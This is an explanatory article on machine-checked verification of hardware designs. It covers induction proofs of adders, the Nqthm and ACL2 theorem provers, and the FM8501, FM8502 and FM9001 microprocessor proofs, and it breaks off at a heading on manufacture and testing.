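# Formal verification of microprocessors and protocols, and whether it can extend to learning systems

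## What a machine-checked proof of a design is

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a hardware or software design does what it should. Engineers write both the design and its intended behaviour as formulas, then prove that anything built to the design must behave as intended. A proof about a real circuit has far too many steps for a person to check without mistakes, so engineers use a theorem prover, a program that finds or checks formal proofs from stated definitions and axioms. *FM8501* (Hunt, 1985) described the first microprocessor verified at the level of its logic gates. Chip makers have since used formal verification on commercial designs, and researchers have begun to try it on neural networks and AI agents, whose inner workings no engineer designed.

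Every machine-checked proof of a design relates a specification, which formally states what the system should do, to an implementation model, which formally describes the design, for instance as a list of gates and the wires between them. The proof usually shows that if the parts behave as the implementation model describes, then the outputs satisfy the specification for every input the design can receive. Because both descriptions are mathematical objects, the proof is only indirectly about the physical chip.

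### An adder of any width

Binary addition works like addition on paper. In each column one adds two digits and the carry from the column to the right, writes down a digit and passes on a carry. A one-bit adder is the circuit for a single column. It takes bits a and b and an incoming carry c, and it produces a sum bit s and an outgoing carry d. With every bit counted as 0 or 1, its specification is

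2d + s = a + b + c

The outgoing carry counts double because it belongs to the next column. In one design that satisfies this, gates set s to 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and d to 1 when at least two of them are. There are only eight combinations of inputs, so one can check them all. *A 1-bit CMOS full adder*, a set of Cambridge lecture slides, describes the adder in more detail, with 24 transistors and twelve internal wires, and checking the eight cases is still enough.

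An adder for longer numbers is a chain of one-bit adders, in which the outgoing carry of each becomes the incoming carry of the next. For example, suppose a two-bit adder receives 3 (binary 11), 2 (binary 10) and an incoming carry of 1. In the right-hand column the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2, so the sum bit is 0 and the carry is 1. In the left-hand column they are 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3, so the sum bit is 1 and the carry is 1. With the final carry in front, the output is 110, which is binary for 6, the sum of 3, 2 and 1.

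That settles one case out of 32 for one width. For a general statement, let A and B be the numbers on the inputs of an n-bit adder, c the incoming carry, S the number that the n sum bits encode, and k the final carry. The specification is

2^n·k + S = A + B + c

The proof is by induction. One proves the statement for width 1, and then proves that if it holds for width n it also holds for width n + 1. Width 1 is the specification of the one-bit adder, which the eight cases have already established. For the step, suppose the equation holds for width n, and attach one more one-bit adder at the left end. It has inputs a and b, incoming carry k, sum bit s and outgoing carry d, and its own specification gives 2d + s = a + b + k. The new column is worth 2^n, so multiply through by that:

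2^(n+1)·d + 2^n·s = 2^n·a + 2^n·b + 2^n·k

Now add this to the equation for width n. The term 2^n·k appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

2^(n+1)·d + (2^n·s + S) = (2^n·a + A) + (2^n·b + B) + c

The brackets hold the sum and the two inputs of an adder with n + 1 bits, so this is the specification for width n + 1, and the proof is complete.

The step uses only the one-bit specification, so an engineer can swap in a different one-bit circuit and recheck eight cases without changing the rest of the proof. Verifications of much larger designs depend on this kind of layering.

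The documentation of Imandra, a present-day theorem prover, contains the same theorem. Imandra proves it without intermediate lemmas once the user tells it to base the induction on the adder's definition. The formal version requires the two inputs to have the same number of bits, a condition that a person might easily leave out. Without it the theorem is false, because this version of the adder stops at the end of the shorter input. For example, adding 3 to an empty list of bits with no carry gives 0.

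### Proof against testing

Engineers usually check an adder by trying it on examples. Two 16-bit inputs and a carry make 33 bits, which gives 2^33 (about 8.6 billion) cases. A computer that runs a billion tests a second can try them all in under nine seconds. Two 32-bit inputs and a carry give 2^65 cases, which would take the same computer about 1,170 years. Testers of all but the smallest designs must therefore pick a sample of cases, and they can miss a fault that appears only for a rare combination of inputs.

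The induction covers every width in a few lines. *The Verification of a Bit-slice ALU* (Hunt and Brock, 1989) uses the same kind of argument on the arithmetic unit of the FM8502, a relative of the FM8501. It proves that a new design with far fewer gates computes exactly what the older, verified design does at every word size. The proof takes the same time whatever the width, even though a wider unit has more gates.

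Testing's one advantage over proof is that a test can run on the manufactured chip, where it may expose a bad connection that no proof about an implementation model can reveal. Engineers who prove their designs correct also simulate them, often first, because simulation catches the easy mistakes with little effort.

Memory makes exhaustive testing even more hopeless, because a processor's behaviour depends on everything stored in it. For machines with memory, the specification and the implementation model are each an interpreter, a function that takes a machine's state and returns the state after a number of steps. *Toward Verified Execution Environments* (Bevier, Hunt and Young, 1987) sets out the theorem that relates the two. For any legal starting state and any number of steps n, there is a number k for which two computations give the same final state. The first runs the specification's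 interpreter for n steps. The second translates the starting state into the terms of the implementation model, runs that model's interpreter for k steps, and translates the result back. The numbers n and k differ because one instruction, a single step for the programmer, may take the hardware many steps.

Machines also respond to interrupts and other events that designers cannot predict. Bevier and colleagues model these with an oracle, a list whose entry for each step is either an outside event or a mark for "nothing happened". A theorem that is true for every such list covers every order in which events might arrive.

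### How Nqthm works

Robert Boyer and J Moore began automating induction in Edinburgh in 1972. Moore and Wirth recall in *Automation of Mathematical Induction as part of the History of Logic* (2013) that until 1973 people thought induction was too creative for a machine. The programs that followed led to Nqthm, the Boyer-Moore theorem prover.

A user of Nqthm writes the specification and the implementation model as functions in a small language based on Lisp. Most of the functions are recursive, meaning they call themselves on smaller inputs. An adder, for example, handles one column and then applies itself to the remaining bits. Nqthm accepts a recursive definition only after proving that the calls eventually stop. Without this check, a user could define f(x) = f(x) + 1, subtract f(x) from both sides to get 0 = 1, and prove anything from that false equation.

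Given a conjecture, the program first simplifies it by rewriting, which means replacing terms by equal terms with the help of definitions and of theorems it has already proved. When simplification fails to finish the job, it tries induction, and it takes the form of the induction from the recursive functions in the conjecture. Boyer and Moore (1983), in *Proof-Checking, Theorem-Proving, and Program Verification*, walk through the law (x·y)·z = x·(y·z), with multiplication defined as repeated addition. That definition recurs on the left-hand factor, so the program chooses induction on x. The case x = 0 is trivial. In the induction step the program unfolds the definition, applies the assumption that the law holds for x, and arrives at

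(y + x·y)·z = y·z + (x·y)·z

It then replaces x·y with a new variable w, which gives (y + w)·z = y·z + w·z. This is the distributive law, which nobody had supplied, and the program proves it by another induction. The whole run took about ten seconds on a DEC 2060, a mainframe of the time.

Such choices are heuristics, or rules of thumb. A bad one wastes time or leads to a dead end, but it cannot make a false statement provable, because every step of a proof must still be valid. A failed attempt is no evidence that the conjecture is false. Boyer and Moore point out that no program can decide every formula of ordinary number theory.

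Harder theorems need a user who breaks them up. Hunt and Brock give the example of two versions of a circuit that selects one of two words. One handles a single bit at a time, and the other handles four at a time so that no signal has to drive too many gates. To prove that the two agree on inputs of equal length, Hunt and Brock first found a more general lemma about the four-bit version, for inputs of any lengths, and had Nqthm prove it. Moore and Wirth mention that for the standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the user has to define a function that does not occur in the theorem, just to suggest the right induction. Natarajan Shankar's verification of Gödel's incompleteness theorem with Nqthm took more than 2,000 definitions and lemmas and about eighteen months.

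Nqthm is therefore only partly automated. It finds the steps between one lemma and the next without help, and it checks all of them. Choosing the lemmas and their order is largely left to the user, which is why Hunt and Brock describe their own use of the program as proof checking. This work is also the main expense. In 1983 Boyer and Moore estimated that mechanically checked proofs of programs cost between 2 and 30 times as much as normal development.

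### ACL2 and the other tools

Boyer and Moore started ACL2 in 1989 as the successor to Nqthm, which was too slow for users who wanted to run their models of commercial microprocessors on industrial test suites. ACL2 is a similar prover for a practical subset of the Common Lisp programming language. An ACL2 model can serve both as a fast simulator and as the subject of a proof. Like Nqthm, ACL2 automates rewriting and induction but fails when a proof needs a lemma that nobody has stated.

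Higher-order logic provers, such as HOL, Isabelle/HOL and PVS, have a richer language in which variables can stand for functions as well as numbers. The Cambridge slides use this to treat each wire as a function from time to values. These provers check every step and automate routine ones, but the user usually directs more of the proof by hand. How much more depends on the problem. *Effective Theorem Proving for Hardware Verification*, for example, describes general strategies for PVS that automate much of the work on an N-bit adder and two small processors.

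Model checking automatically explores all states of a system model to see whether a property holds. It needs no lemmas, and when the property fails it can usually produce a run that shows the failure. It is limited by the size of the system, since each extra bit of storage can double the number of states. In *Relational STE and Theorem Proving*, O'Leary, Kaivola and Melham of Intel and Oxford report that most industrial circuits need to be split into subproblems before their form of model checking can handle them. They use a theorem prover to combine the results.

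A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and an SMT solver does the same for formulas that include arithmetic. To verify a 32-bit adder, an engineer asks the solver for inputs on which the output differs from the correct sum. If the solver proves that none exist, the adder is correct at 32 bits. Each other width needs a new run, because these procedures do not include induction. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the formula's size, and no solver can always give an answer for formulas that multiply unbounded integer variables together.

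### The trusted base

A proof bears on the real system only if a number of other things are right, and together these make up the trusted base. Bevier and colleagues hoped to verify a compiler, an operating system and a processor as one stack, and even then, they wrote, confidence would rest on the soundness of the tools and the correct fabrication of the chip. Errors in the trusted base have caused failures in verified distributed systems, and the Spectre attacks exploited timing effects that processor specifications leave out. For the adder, the trusted base contains the following:

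- The prover, along with the compiler and the computer that run it. A bug in any of them could let a false theorem through.
- The specification. The equation for the adder contains nothing about time. The Cambridge slides define one adder whose output appears at once and another whose output appears a step later, and a surrounding circuit may work with only one of them.
- The implementation model. It treats wires as either true or false and transistors as perfect switches. It must also be free of contradiction: a model that by mistake connects a wire to both power and ground describes an impossible circuit, and an impossible circuit satisfies every specification.
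- The conditions of the theorem, such as inputs of equal length or a legal starting state. Whoever uses the circuit has to respect them.
- The path from the model to the object. Software turns the netlist, the list of gates and wires from which a chip is made, into a layout, and a factory turns the layout into silicon.
- The physical surroundings. Heat, voltage and wear must stay within the range in which the gates behave like the gates in the model.

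## FM8501: the first gate-level proof of a microprocessor

The FM8501 was the subject of Warren Hunt's dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin. Boyer and Moore supervised it, and Hunt published it as a book in 1994. The bookseller Powell's synopsis of the book compares the machine to the PDP-11, a successful minicomputer of the 1970s. Hunt wanted to see whether he could write both the programmer's view of a processor and its design in Nqthm's logic, then have Nqthm check that the two agree. Nqthm's earlier successes had been in mathematics and the theory of computation. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Boyer-Moore Theorem Prover (NQTHM)* lists, just before the FM8501, a 1983 proof that RSA encryption is invertible and a 1984 proof that no program can solve the halting problem for a simple form of Lisp.

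### The machine as a programmer sees it

The FM8501 works on 16-bit words. Its memory holds 65,536 (64K) words, the most that a 16-bit address can distinguish. The processor has eight 16-bit registers, which are small, fast stores for the numbers in use. One register is the program counter, which contains the address of the next instruction. Four one-bit condition flags record whether an operation produced a carry, an overflow, a zero or a negative number.

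Each instruction takes up one word and has two operands, a and b, and its result replaces b. An operand can be in a register, or in memory at an address held in a register. For an operand in memory, the instruction can also subtract one from that register beforehand or add one to it afterwards, which helps a program step through a table. Every instruction allows all of these modes for both operands.

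The arithmetic-logic unit (ALU) has sixteen operation codes, which cover addition and subtraction (with or without a carry from an earlier step), negation, three kinds of right shift, and logical operations such as AND. There is no code for multiplication, so a programmer has to build it from additions and shifts.

Hunt's specification of this machine is an interpreter, soft-int, which executes one instruction per step. Its state p has six parts: the memory, the registers and the four flags. With L′ standing for the list L without its first entry, the definition is

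soft-int(p, L) = p, if L is empty

soft-int(p, L) = soft-int(next-macro-state(p), L′), otherwise

The function next-macro-state fetches the instruction at the program counter and computes all six parts of the new state. It updates the registers in a fixed order, adding one to the program counter, decrementing the register of operand a and then that of operand b, storing the result, and incrementing the two operand registers in the same order. Only the program counter update happens for every instruction. The order matters when both operands use the same register, and a manual in English could easily leave it unclear. Bevier and colleagues argue that several pages of formulas specify a processor better than hundreds of pages of text, because the formulas are quicker to read and have only one meaning.

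The list L serves only as a counter here, since soft-int executes one instruction for each entry and ignores its contents. The definition needs a counter because the processor would otherwise run forever, and Nqthm would reject a recursion that never ends.

p contains 1,048,708 bits, nearly all of them in memory. The machine therefore has 2^1,048,708 states that a programmer could tell apart, and a proof has to cover all of them.

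### The machine as its designer sees it

Hunt's implementation model describes the same machine one clock cycle at a time, a clock cycle being one period of the signal that synchronizes the processor's parts. An instruction takes many cycles because the processor has to fetch the instruction and its operands, compute the result and store it. Microcode, a small fixed program in the processor's read-only memory, puts these steps in order. In each cycle, the microcode and the current instruction determine which parts pass data to which.

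The full state s consists of everything in p plus an internal state that no program can read. The internal state includes the instruction register, which holds the current instruction, the latches that hold the inputs and the output of the ALU, and a register with the current position in the microcode. The interpreter for this level is big-machine-int:

big-machine-int(s, K) = s, if K is empty

big-machine-int(s, K) = big-machine-int(next-micro-state(s, e), K′), otherwise

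Here e is the first entry of K, and K′ is the rest. Unlike the entries of L, those of K have an effect. Each contains the values of two signals that reach the processor from outside during one cycle. The reset signal restarts the processor. The data-acknowledge signal confirms that the memory has responded to a request. The definition allows any values for both signals in any cycle, so K is an oracle.

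In this model, the logic between the registers consists of individual gates of seven types, such as AND, NOT and NAND. Latches, register files and memories are single units whose contents change once per cycle. The University of Texas at Austin's *Some Examples of Nqthm-1992 Use* describes the FM8501's implementation as a register-transfer model, meaning clocked registers with logic between them, while the university's note on the dissertation calls the machine the first microprocessor verified at the gate level. Both descriptions are right if "gate level" is taken to refer only to the logic and not to the storage.

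### Gates as functions

Hunt wrote each circuit as a function in the logic, with the circuit's inputs as arguments and its outputs as the value. Hunt and Brock explain the method with a selector, a circuit that passes on one of two inputs depending on a control bit. For single bits a and b and control bit c, the selector consists of four gates:

b-if(c, a, b) = nand(nand(c, a), nand(not(c), b))

A NAND gate outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. If c is 1, the inner gates output not(a) and 1, so the outer gate outputs a. If c is 0, the inner gates output 1 and not(b), so the outer gate outputs b.

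A selector for whole words applies b-if to one pair of bits and then calls itself on the remaining ones. Let A consist of a first bit a followed by the bits A′, and B of a first bit b followed by B′. Then

bv-if(c, A, B) = the empty word, if A is empty

bv-if(c, A, B) = b-if(c, a, b) followed by bv-if(c, A′, B′), otherwise

This definition describes selectors of every width. The theorem is that, for A and B of equal length, bv-if gives A when c is 1 and B when c is 0. Nqthm proves it without help, by an induction like the one for the adder. If the theorem holds for A′ and B′, then when c is 1 the output is a followed by A′, which is A, and when c is 0 it is b followed by B′, which is B.

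To get an actual circuit, one picks a width and unfolds the definition until only gates remain. For two bits the result is

nand(nand(c, a0), nand(not(c), b0)), followed by nand(nand(c, a1), nand(not(c), b1))

These are eight gates. At 16 bits there are 64, and the wire for c has to drive 32 gate inputs.

The FM8501's ALU uses many such selectors. It computes the results of all sixteen operation codes at the same time, and a tree of fifteen selectors, controlled by the four bits of the code, passes on the one the instruction needs. This is wasteful, but it made the proof easier because Hunt could analyze each operation separately and then use the theorem about selectors to combine the analyses.

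He could also reuse results from one operation to the next. To compute b − a, for example, the circuit inverts the bits of a and adds the result to b with an incoming carry of 1. For 5 − 3 in four bits, inverting 3 (binary 0011) gives 12 (1100), and 5 + 12 + 1 is 18. Four bits can't hold 18, so the adder drops the 16, leaving 2. In general, inverting an n-bit number a gives 2^n − 1 − a, so the circuit computes b + 2^n − a, and dropping the 2^n leaves b − a whenever a is no larger than b. With this identity, he could turn a theorem about the adder into one about the subtracter.

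Hunt proved the ALU correct for bit vectors, natural numbers and integers. These are separate claims because the same bits can stand for different numbers. In 16 bits, 32,767 + 1 gives a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, which is correctly 32,768 as a natural number but −32,768 in the usual code for signed integers. The overflow flag signals this error, and its circuit sets it when the two inputs have the same sign and the output has the opposite one. In 1989 Hunt and Brock knew of no other ALU with a complete proof for both natural number and integer arithmetic.

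### The equivalence theorem

The main theorem relates soft-int to big-machine-int. It uses four more functions:

- make-concrete-state takes a programmer-visible state p and adds an internal state to it.
- init sets the internal state so that the processor is ready to execute an instruction.
- abs-prog-state goes in the other direction. It drops the internal state and keeps the part that a programmer can see.
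- suitable-clock takes the list L and returns a list of clock cycles.

Write s0 for init(make-concrete-state(p)), the full state from which the hardware starts. The theorem, as Bevier and colleagues give it, is that if s0 is a legal state, then

soft-int(p, L) = abs-prog-state(big-machine-int(s0, suitable-clock(L)))

The theorem states that executing instructions according to the specification gives the same final contents of memory, registers and flags as running the gate-level design for a suitable list of cycles and ignoring its internal state. This holds for any initial contents and any number of instructions.

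The legal-state condition requires the memory and the register file to have the right dimensions. An engineer would assume this, but the theorem must state it because functions in the Boyer-Moore logic can take any object as an argument. Without the condition, the theorem would have to hold even if p were the number 7 or a machine with five registers.

Nqthm's logic cannot express "there exists", so Hunt could not state the theorem in the usual mathematical form, that there exists a list of cycles for which the two sides agree. Instead, he had to supply a function, suitable-clock, that computes a list, and prove that the two sides agree for that list. This takes more effort than proving that some list exists, but one can run suitable-clock to see how many cycles the design needs.

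### One addition at both levels

Suppose the program counter contains 100, and the word at address 100 encodes an addition. Operand a is the memory word whose address is in register 1, and the instruction also increments register 1 by one afterwards. Operand b is register 2. Register 1 contains 500, the memory word at address 500 contains 7, and register 2 contains 5.

soft-int does everything in one step. The program counter becomes 101, register 2 becomes 12, and register 1 becomes 501. All four flags become 0, because the sum produced no carry or overflow and is neither zero nor negative. Memory stays as it was.

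At the lower level, the same instruction might take ten cycles. The processor parts in the table below are the FM8501's, but the number and order of the cycles are illustrative.

| Cycle | What happens in the hardware | What changes for the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The address 100 goes out to memory | Nothing |
| 2 | The processor waits for memory | Nothing |
| 3 | Memory acknowledges, and the instruction enters the instruction register | Nothing |
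| 4 | The incrementer adds one to the program counter | Program counter becomes 101 |
| 5 | The address 500 goes out to memory | Nothing |
| 6 | Memory acknowledges, and 7 enters an ALU input latch | Nothing |
| 7 | The 5 from register 2 enters the other input latch | Nothing |
| 8 | The ALU adds, and 12 enters the data output register | Nothing |
| 9 | The 12 goes to register 2 | Register 2 becomes 12, flags become 0 |
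| 10 | The incrementer adds one to register 1 | Register 1 becomes 501 |

For this instruction, a suitable clock is a list of ten entries in which reset is always off and the memory acknowledges in the third and sixth entries. Running big-machine-int on this list and then dropping the internal state gives the same state as soft-int.

The two levels agree only when the instruction is complete. After nine cycles, register 2 contains the sum but register 1 still contains 500, so the registers match neither the specified state before the instruction nor the one after it. The theorem does not cover these intermediate states, which are harmless as long as nothing outside the processor acts on them.

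Going from one instruction to many takes another induction. By the definition of big-machine-int, running it on one list of cycles and then continuing with another is the same as running it once on the two lists joined together, so the clocks of successive instructions can be chained. However, the theorem starts from a state that init has just set up, and the latches still contain the 7, the 5 and the 12 when the next instruction begins. The induction therefore also needs a proof that such leftover values cannot influence anything later.

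In the theorem as printed, suitable-clock takes only L as an argument, which is puzzling because it would need the starting state p to determine which instructions will run. The number of cycles on a microcoded machine usually depends on the instruction, since fetching an operand from memory takes longer than reading a register. The corresponding function in the operating-system proof by Bevier and colleagues does take the state as an argument, so the printed version is probably an abbreviation.

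### What a suitable clock leaves open

The theorem covers every program and every choice of data. It even covers programs that overwrite their own instructions, because soft-int fetches each instruction from the current contents of memory.

The theorem doesn't limit how slow the processor can be. The specification is written in terms of instructions, which can take however many cycles suitable-clock returns. A design that needed a million cycles for each addition could satisfy the same equation. Anyone who needs a program to finish by a deadline has to check suitable-clock and how long a cycle lasts on the real chip.

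Slow memory raises a more difficult problem. A memory chip may respond quickly to one request and slowly to the next, so the processor waits for the data-acknowledge signal. Although big-machine-int accepts any pattern of acknowledgements, the theorem covers only the pattern in the list that suitable-clock returns. A faulty design could work when memory takes exactly two cycles to respond but store garbage when it takes three. If suitable-clock always returned lists with a two-cycle delay, the theorem would still be true of this design. Ruling it out would require proving the equation for every list of cycles in which reset stays off and every request eventually gets a response.

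Depending on how Hunt defined suitable-clock, the printed theorem could cover every combination of memory delays. The theorem holds for every list L, and soft-int ignores what the entries contain. The entries could therefore record how long memory takes to respond to each request, and suitable-clock could build its list from them. The equation looks the same either way, so a reader has to check the definitions of its functions to know how much it proves.

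The proof has a similar gap for reset. In the theorem, init puts the processor in a state where it is ready to execute an instruction. A real chip has unpredictable contents when the power comes on, and the theorem doesn't show that the reset signal brings it from there to a ready state. The equation also leaves out what a reset does in the middle of an instruction.

The FM8501 has no interrupts, the signals that a keyboard or disk sends to make a processor break off its current program. Bevier and colleagues list device interrupts, memory management and a protected mode for the operating system as the three features that the machine still lacked for running several programs at once. They therefore had to verify their operating system against a different machine, which had these features but existed only as a specification.

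The model does not represent time within a clock cycle. It treats the outputs of the logic as functions of its inputs, available when the next cycle begins. In a real circuit, each gate takes time to respond. Hunt and Brock unfolded the FM8501's ALU into gates and found that at 16 bits the longest path runs through 58 of them. Each additional bit of width adds three gates to the path, because the carry passes through three gates in every column of the adder. If the clock ticks before the signal has passed through all 58 gates, the registers store a wrong value, an error the theorem does not rule out.

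The model also leaves out electrical load, so a value can be used in any number of places. One signal in the 16-bit ALU has to drive 272 gate inputs, which Hunt and Brock call unrealistic. The number is so high because the lowest bit of the operation code controls eight selectors in the ALU's selector tree, and each selector uses that bit in two gates for every bit of the word. Each additional bit in the word therefore adds 16 inputs. The model also has only the values true and false, so it cannot represent a wire that nothing drives or a voltage between the two levels.

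### The FM8502, and why neither machine became a chip

Moore, the first user of the FM8501 to ask for changes, was designing an assembler for it, a program that translates a readable form of machine instructions into binary. According to the University of Texas at Austin, he wanted 32-bit words and extra bits in each instruction to let the programmer control the condition flags. The result was the FM8502. In *Microprocessor design verification*, Hunt (1989) reports the proof that the FM8502's gate-level design meets its instruction-level specification.

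Hunt had written the FM8501's design with the word length as a parameter and proved his theorems about the logic by induction on that length, so they already held at 32 bits. Doubling the word size would normally mean redoing much of the work, since a 32-bit ALU is a different circuit with about twice as many gates. The new flag controls and instruction format changed the machine but did not affect the theorems about adders, shifters and selectors.

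The FM8502 also received a new ALU, which handles three bits at a time and works out the carries within each group in advance. Its operations share gates, so its structure no longer follows the list of operations, and a direct proof about arithmetic would have been difficult. Hunt and Brock avoided one by proving the new ALU equal to the old, so that everything Hunt had shown carried over. They designed and verified the new one in several weeks, and Nqthm needed 15 minutes on a Sun workstation to check the whole proof. When they made a mistake in the design, the program often got stuck at the very place where the mistake was. The differences between the two circuits are large:

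| | FM8501 ALU, 16 bits | New ALU, 16 bits | FM8501 ALU, 32 bits | New ALU, 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 2,585 | 483 | 5,145 | 851 |
| Most gate inputs on one signal | 272 | 7 | 528 | 7 |
| Gates on the longest path | 58 | 29 | 106 | 41 |

Hunt and Brock judged the new ALU comparable to working circuits of the time, so its size was no longer an obstacle to building the machine. In 1987, Bevier and colleagues expected to construct the FM8501 "in the near future". In *Hardware Verification at Computational Logic, Inc*, Brock and Hunt (1990) described manufacturing the FM8502 as their main project and hoped to finish it that year. Neither machine was built. According to the University of Texas at Austin, the way Hunt had expressed the gate-level designs made building them impractical.

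Manufacturing a chip requires a netlist that names every gate and wire, but a function in the logic describes only how outputs depend on inputs. The old and new ALUs are equal as functions, so no theorem about their outputs can distinguish them, even though one has six times as many gates as the other at 32 bits. The logic therefore provided no way to count a circuit's gates or check how many inputs a signal drives.

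Hunt and Brock had a program that unfolded the definitions into gates and stated the result as a theorem for Nqthm to check. But the definitions do not fully determine the circuit. In the two-bit selector above, not(c) appears twice, and the function does not specify whether to use two inverters or one inverter with two wires leading from it. Their program produced two inverters. The method also covered only logic without storage, whereas a processor contains many registers.

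Brock and Hunt's plan for the FM8502 suggests what else was missing. They wanted a description with every internal gate and register, every pad where a signal enters or leaves the chip, and all the circuitry for testing the finished part. By then they had begun to define a hardware description language in which a circuit is a piece of data that functions can inspect. Brock, Hunt and Kaufmann (1994) admit in *The FM9001 Microprocessor Proof* that they found it difficult to understand why they had taken so long to make this change, since the makers of commercial design software had worked that way for years.

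## FM9001: a verified design that was manufactured, and the software proved on top of it

In November 1989, Brock and Hunt defined DUAL-EVAL, a simulator written in Nqthm's logic for circuits represented as lists. Brock and colleagues call this step "a turning point". Brock and Hunt had also tried the usual method of the HOL provers, which treats a circuit as a formula relating the values on its wires. Neither such a formula nor Hunt's functions gave them a way to count gates or follow a wire, but both are possible with a list because functions can take it apart. Brock and Hunt used the new method to design the FM9001, a 32-bit processor based on the FM8502, and the chip maker LSI Logic manufactured it in 1991.

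### A circuit as a piece of data

The one-bit adder shows the difference. As functions of the inputs a, b and c, its sum and carry are

s = xor(xor(a, b), c)

d = or(and(a, b), and(xor(a, b), c))

where xor gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. As with not(c) in the two-bit selector, the formulas leave open whether the repeated term xor(a, b) is one gate or two. For DUAL-EVAL, the adder is a list with an entry for each part:

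| Part | Kind | Input wires | Output wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | half adder | A, B | SUM1, CARRY1 |
| T1 | half adder | SUM1, C | SUM, CARRY2 |
| T2 | OR gate | CARRY1, CARRY2 | CARRY |

A half adder is a smaller module whose own list contains an XOR gate for the sum and an AND gate for the carry. The adder therefore has five gates. Only one of them computes the XOR of A and B, and its output wire, SUM1, connects to two gate inputs inside T1.

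DUAL-EVAL takes the list and the input values, and evaluates the parts in order. With A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, T0 sets SUM1 to 1 and CARRY1 to 0. T1 then sets SUM to 0 and CARRY2 to 1, and T2 sets CARRY to 1. The output is binary 10, or 2. The adder is correct if applying DUAL-EVAL to this list gives the specified sum and carry for all input values.

Simulating one clock cycle of a circuit with registers takes two passes. The first computes the value on every wire from the inputs and the registers' current contents, and the second uses those values to compute the registers' new contents.

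Proofs in this style are harder, as Brock and colleagues concede, because they involve the simulator as well as the circuit. The FM9001 proof needed 1,894 supporting definitions and lemmas, compared with 230 for the FM8501, although it also proves more. To keep the work manageable, Brock and Hunt proved one lemma about each module's outputs and, if the module has registers, another about the registers' next contents. A proof about a larger circuit can then use these lemmas and ignore the gates inside the module.

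They also wrote functions that generate circuits of any width, and proved by induction that every generated circuit is correct. One function generates selectors with buffers, gates that pass on the same value with a stronger signal. This solves the problem of overloaded signals in the FM8501's ALU. In *FM9001 Specification and Verification*, Chau (2017) verified the whole netlist again in ACL2, partly to provide a library of such generators.

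### Checking that a factory can build it

Brock and Hunt also defined a function that checks whether a circuit is well formed. At first it looked only for syntax errors and for loops of gates that contain no register, which would leave DUAL-EVAL no order in which to compute the gates' values. After verifying each circuit, they translated it into LSI Logic's netlist language, NDL, and ran the company's tools on the result. Whenever the tools found a problem, they changed the checker to reject circuits with that problem.

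The checker came to reject overloaded wires, badly distributed clock signals and names that LSI Logic's software could not accept. It also tracks types of wire. Some buffers can disconnect their output so that several devices can share a wire. The checker rejects a circuit in which such a wire leads straight into an inverter, because the inverter needs a definite 0 or 1. Moore used the checker to translate his own verified circuit, which lets processors reach agreement when some are faulty, without having to learn LSI Logic's tools.

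A circuit that passes the checker can still have electrical faults, because the checker calculates load crudely and DUAL-EVAL assumes that all signals settle within the clock cycle. Brock and Hunt examined delays with LSI Logic's timing tool and found, for example, that their attempt to speed up the zero-detection circuit had gained nothing. The translation into NDL must also be trusted, since an ordinary Lisp program outside the logic performs it.

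### From instructions to gates

The FM9001 has sixteen 32-bit registers, four flags and up to 2^32 words of external memory. Every instruction can store its result conditionally, depending on the flags, so the machine needs no separate branch instructions. To jump, a program adds a number to the program counter and stores the result only if the condition holds.

Brock and Hunt specified the machine at four levels:

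| Level | What it describes |
|---|---|
| User | The effect of each instruction on memory, registers and flags |
| Two-valued | Registers and the logic between them, cycle by cycle, with every signal 0 or 1 |
| Four-valued | The same, with the wires that processor and memory share |
| Netlist | Every gate, latch, register and wire, including the circuitry for testing the chip |

The two middle levels exist only to divide the proof into steps, and Brock and Hunt never completed the two-valued one. The main theorem relates the top level to the bottom one. Let s be a state that a programmer can see, n a number of instructions, h the netlist and i the list of signals that reach the chip from outside in each cycle. The theorem is

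FM9001(s, n) = map-up(simulate(h, map-down(s), i, c))

This is an interpreter equivalence theorem like the FM8501's, in which map-down adds the internal state and map-up removes it. The number of cycles c is a function of the starting state and the outside signals, so it can depend on which instructions run. The printed theorem for the FM8501 left this unclear.

The theorem requires that the state s be legal and that, for c cycles, the outside signals not reset the chip, put it into test mode or tell it to hold (pause for another device). Because h models the external memory as well as the chip, anyone who builds a computer around the FM9001 also has to connect a memory that behaves like the model. The memory model requires the processor to follow a protocol, which includes keeping an address steady during a read or write, and the proof shows that the processor does so.

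The theorem and all its definitions take up 9,992 lines. To learn what the machine does, a programmer needs only the 915 lines that define the user level. Anyone judging whether the theorem applies to a real chip should also read the 197 lines of the statement and the 3,459 lines that define the hardware language, because a mistake there could make the simulated gates differ from real ones. The 3,479 lines of the netlist need less scrutiny because the theorem is the evidence that the netlist is right. The other 1,942 lines, which compute c, also need less scrutiny because any c that satisfies the equation will do unless speed matters.

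The proof consists of at least six million steps, which Nqthm found by trying more than nineteen million. Lisp utilities generated many of the lemmas, and a utility could have redefined the command for proving a lemma so that it always succeeded. Brock and colleagues therefore provided a way to write every definition and lemma into a single file, which Nqthm can check without the utilities.

### Reset from an unknown state

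The FM9001's register file alone has 512 bits, so the chip could power on in any of at least 2^512 states. Brock, Hunt and Kaufmann showed with a single simulation that the reset signal works from all of them.

Each signal in the simulation has one of four values: 0, 1, Z for a wire that nothing drives, or X for unknown. A gate's output is known if its known inputs determine it. For example, and(0, X) is 0 because the output is 0 whatever the second input is, while and(1, X) is X. The simulation begins with X in every storage element. Nineteen cycles after the reset signal goes off, no X remains and the processor is ready for its first instruction.

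This covers every real starting state because of a property called monotonicity, which means that replacing an X in the inputs with any other value doesn't change outputs that were already known. The proof establishes monotonicity first for gates, then for storage elements, and then by induction for whole circuits, and another induction extends it to any number of cycles. A real starting state is the all-X state with each X replaced by a value. Since the final state of the simulation contains no X, every real starting state must lead to that same final state.

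The method can fail to confirm that a circuit resets correctly, but it cannot pass a circuit that doesn't. For example, if x is unknown, the simulator treats not(x) as unknown too, so it computes and(x, not(x)) as unknown even though the real output is always 0.

A further proof shows that the state after reset meets the main theorem's requirements for a starting state. This closes a gap in Hunt's verification of the FM8501. Because the result holds for every internal state before the reset, it also covers a reset in the middle of an instruction, though not what happens to an unfinished write to memory.

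### Manufacture and testing

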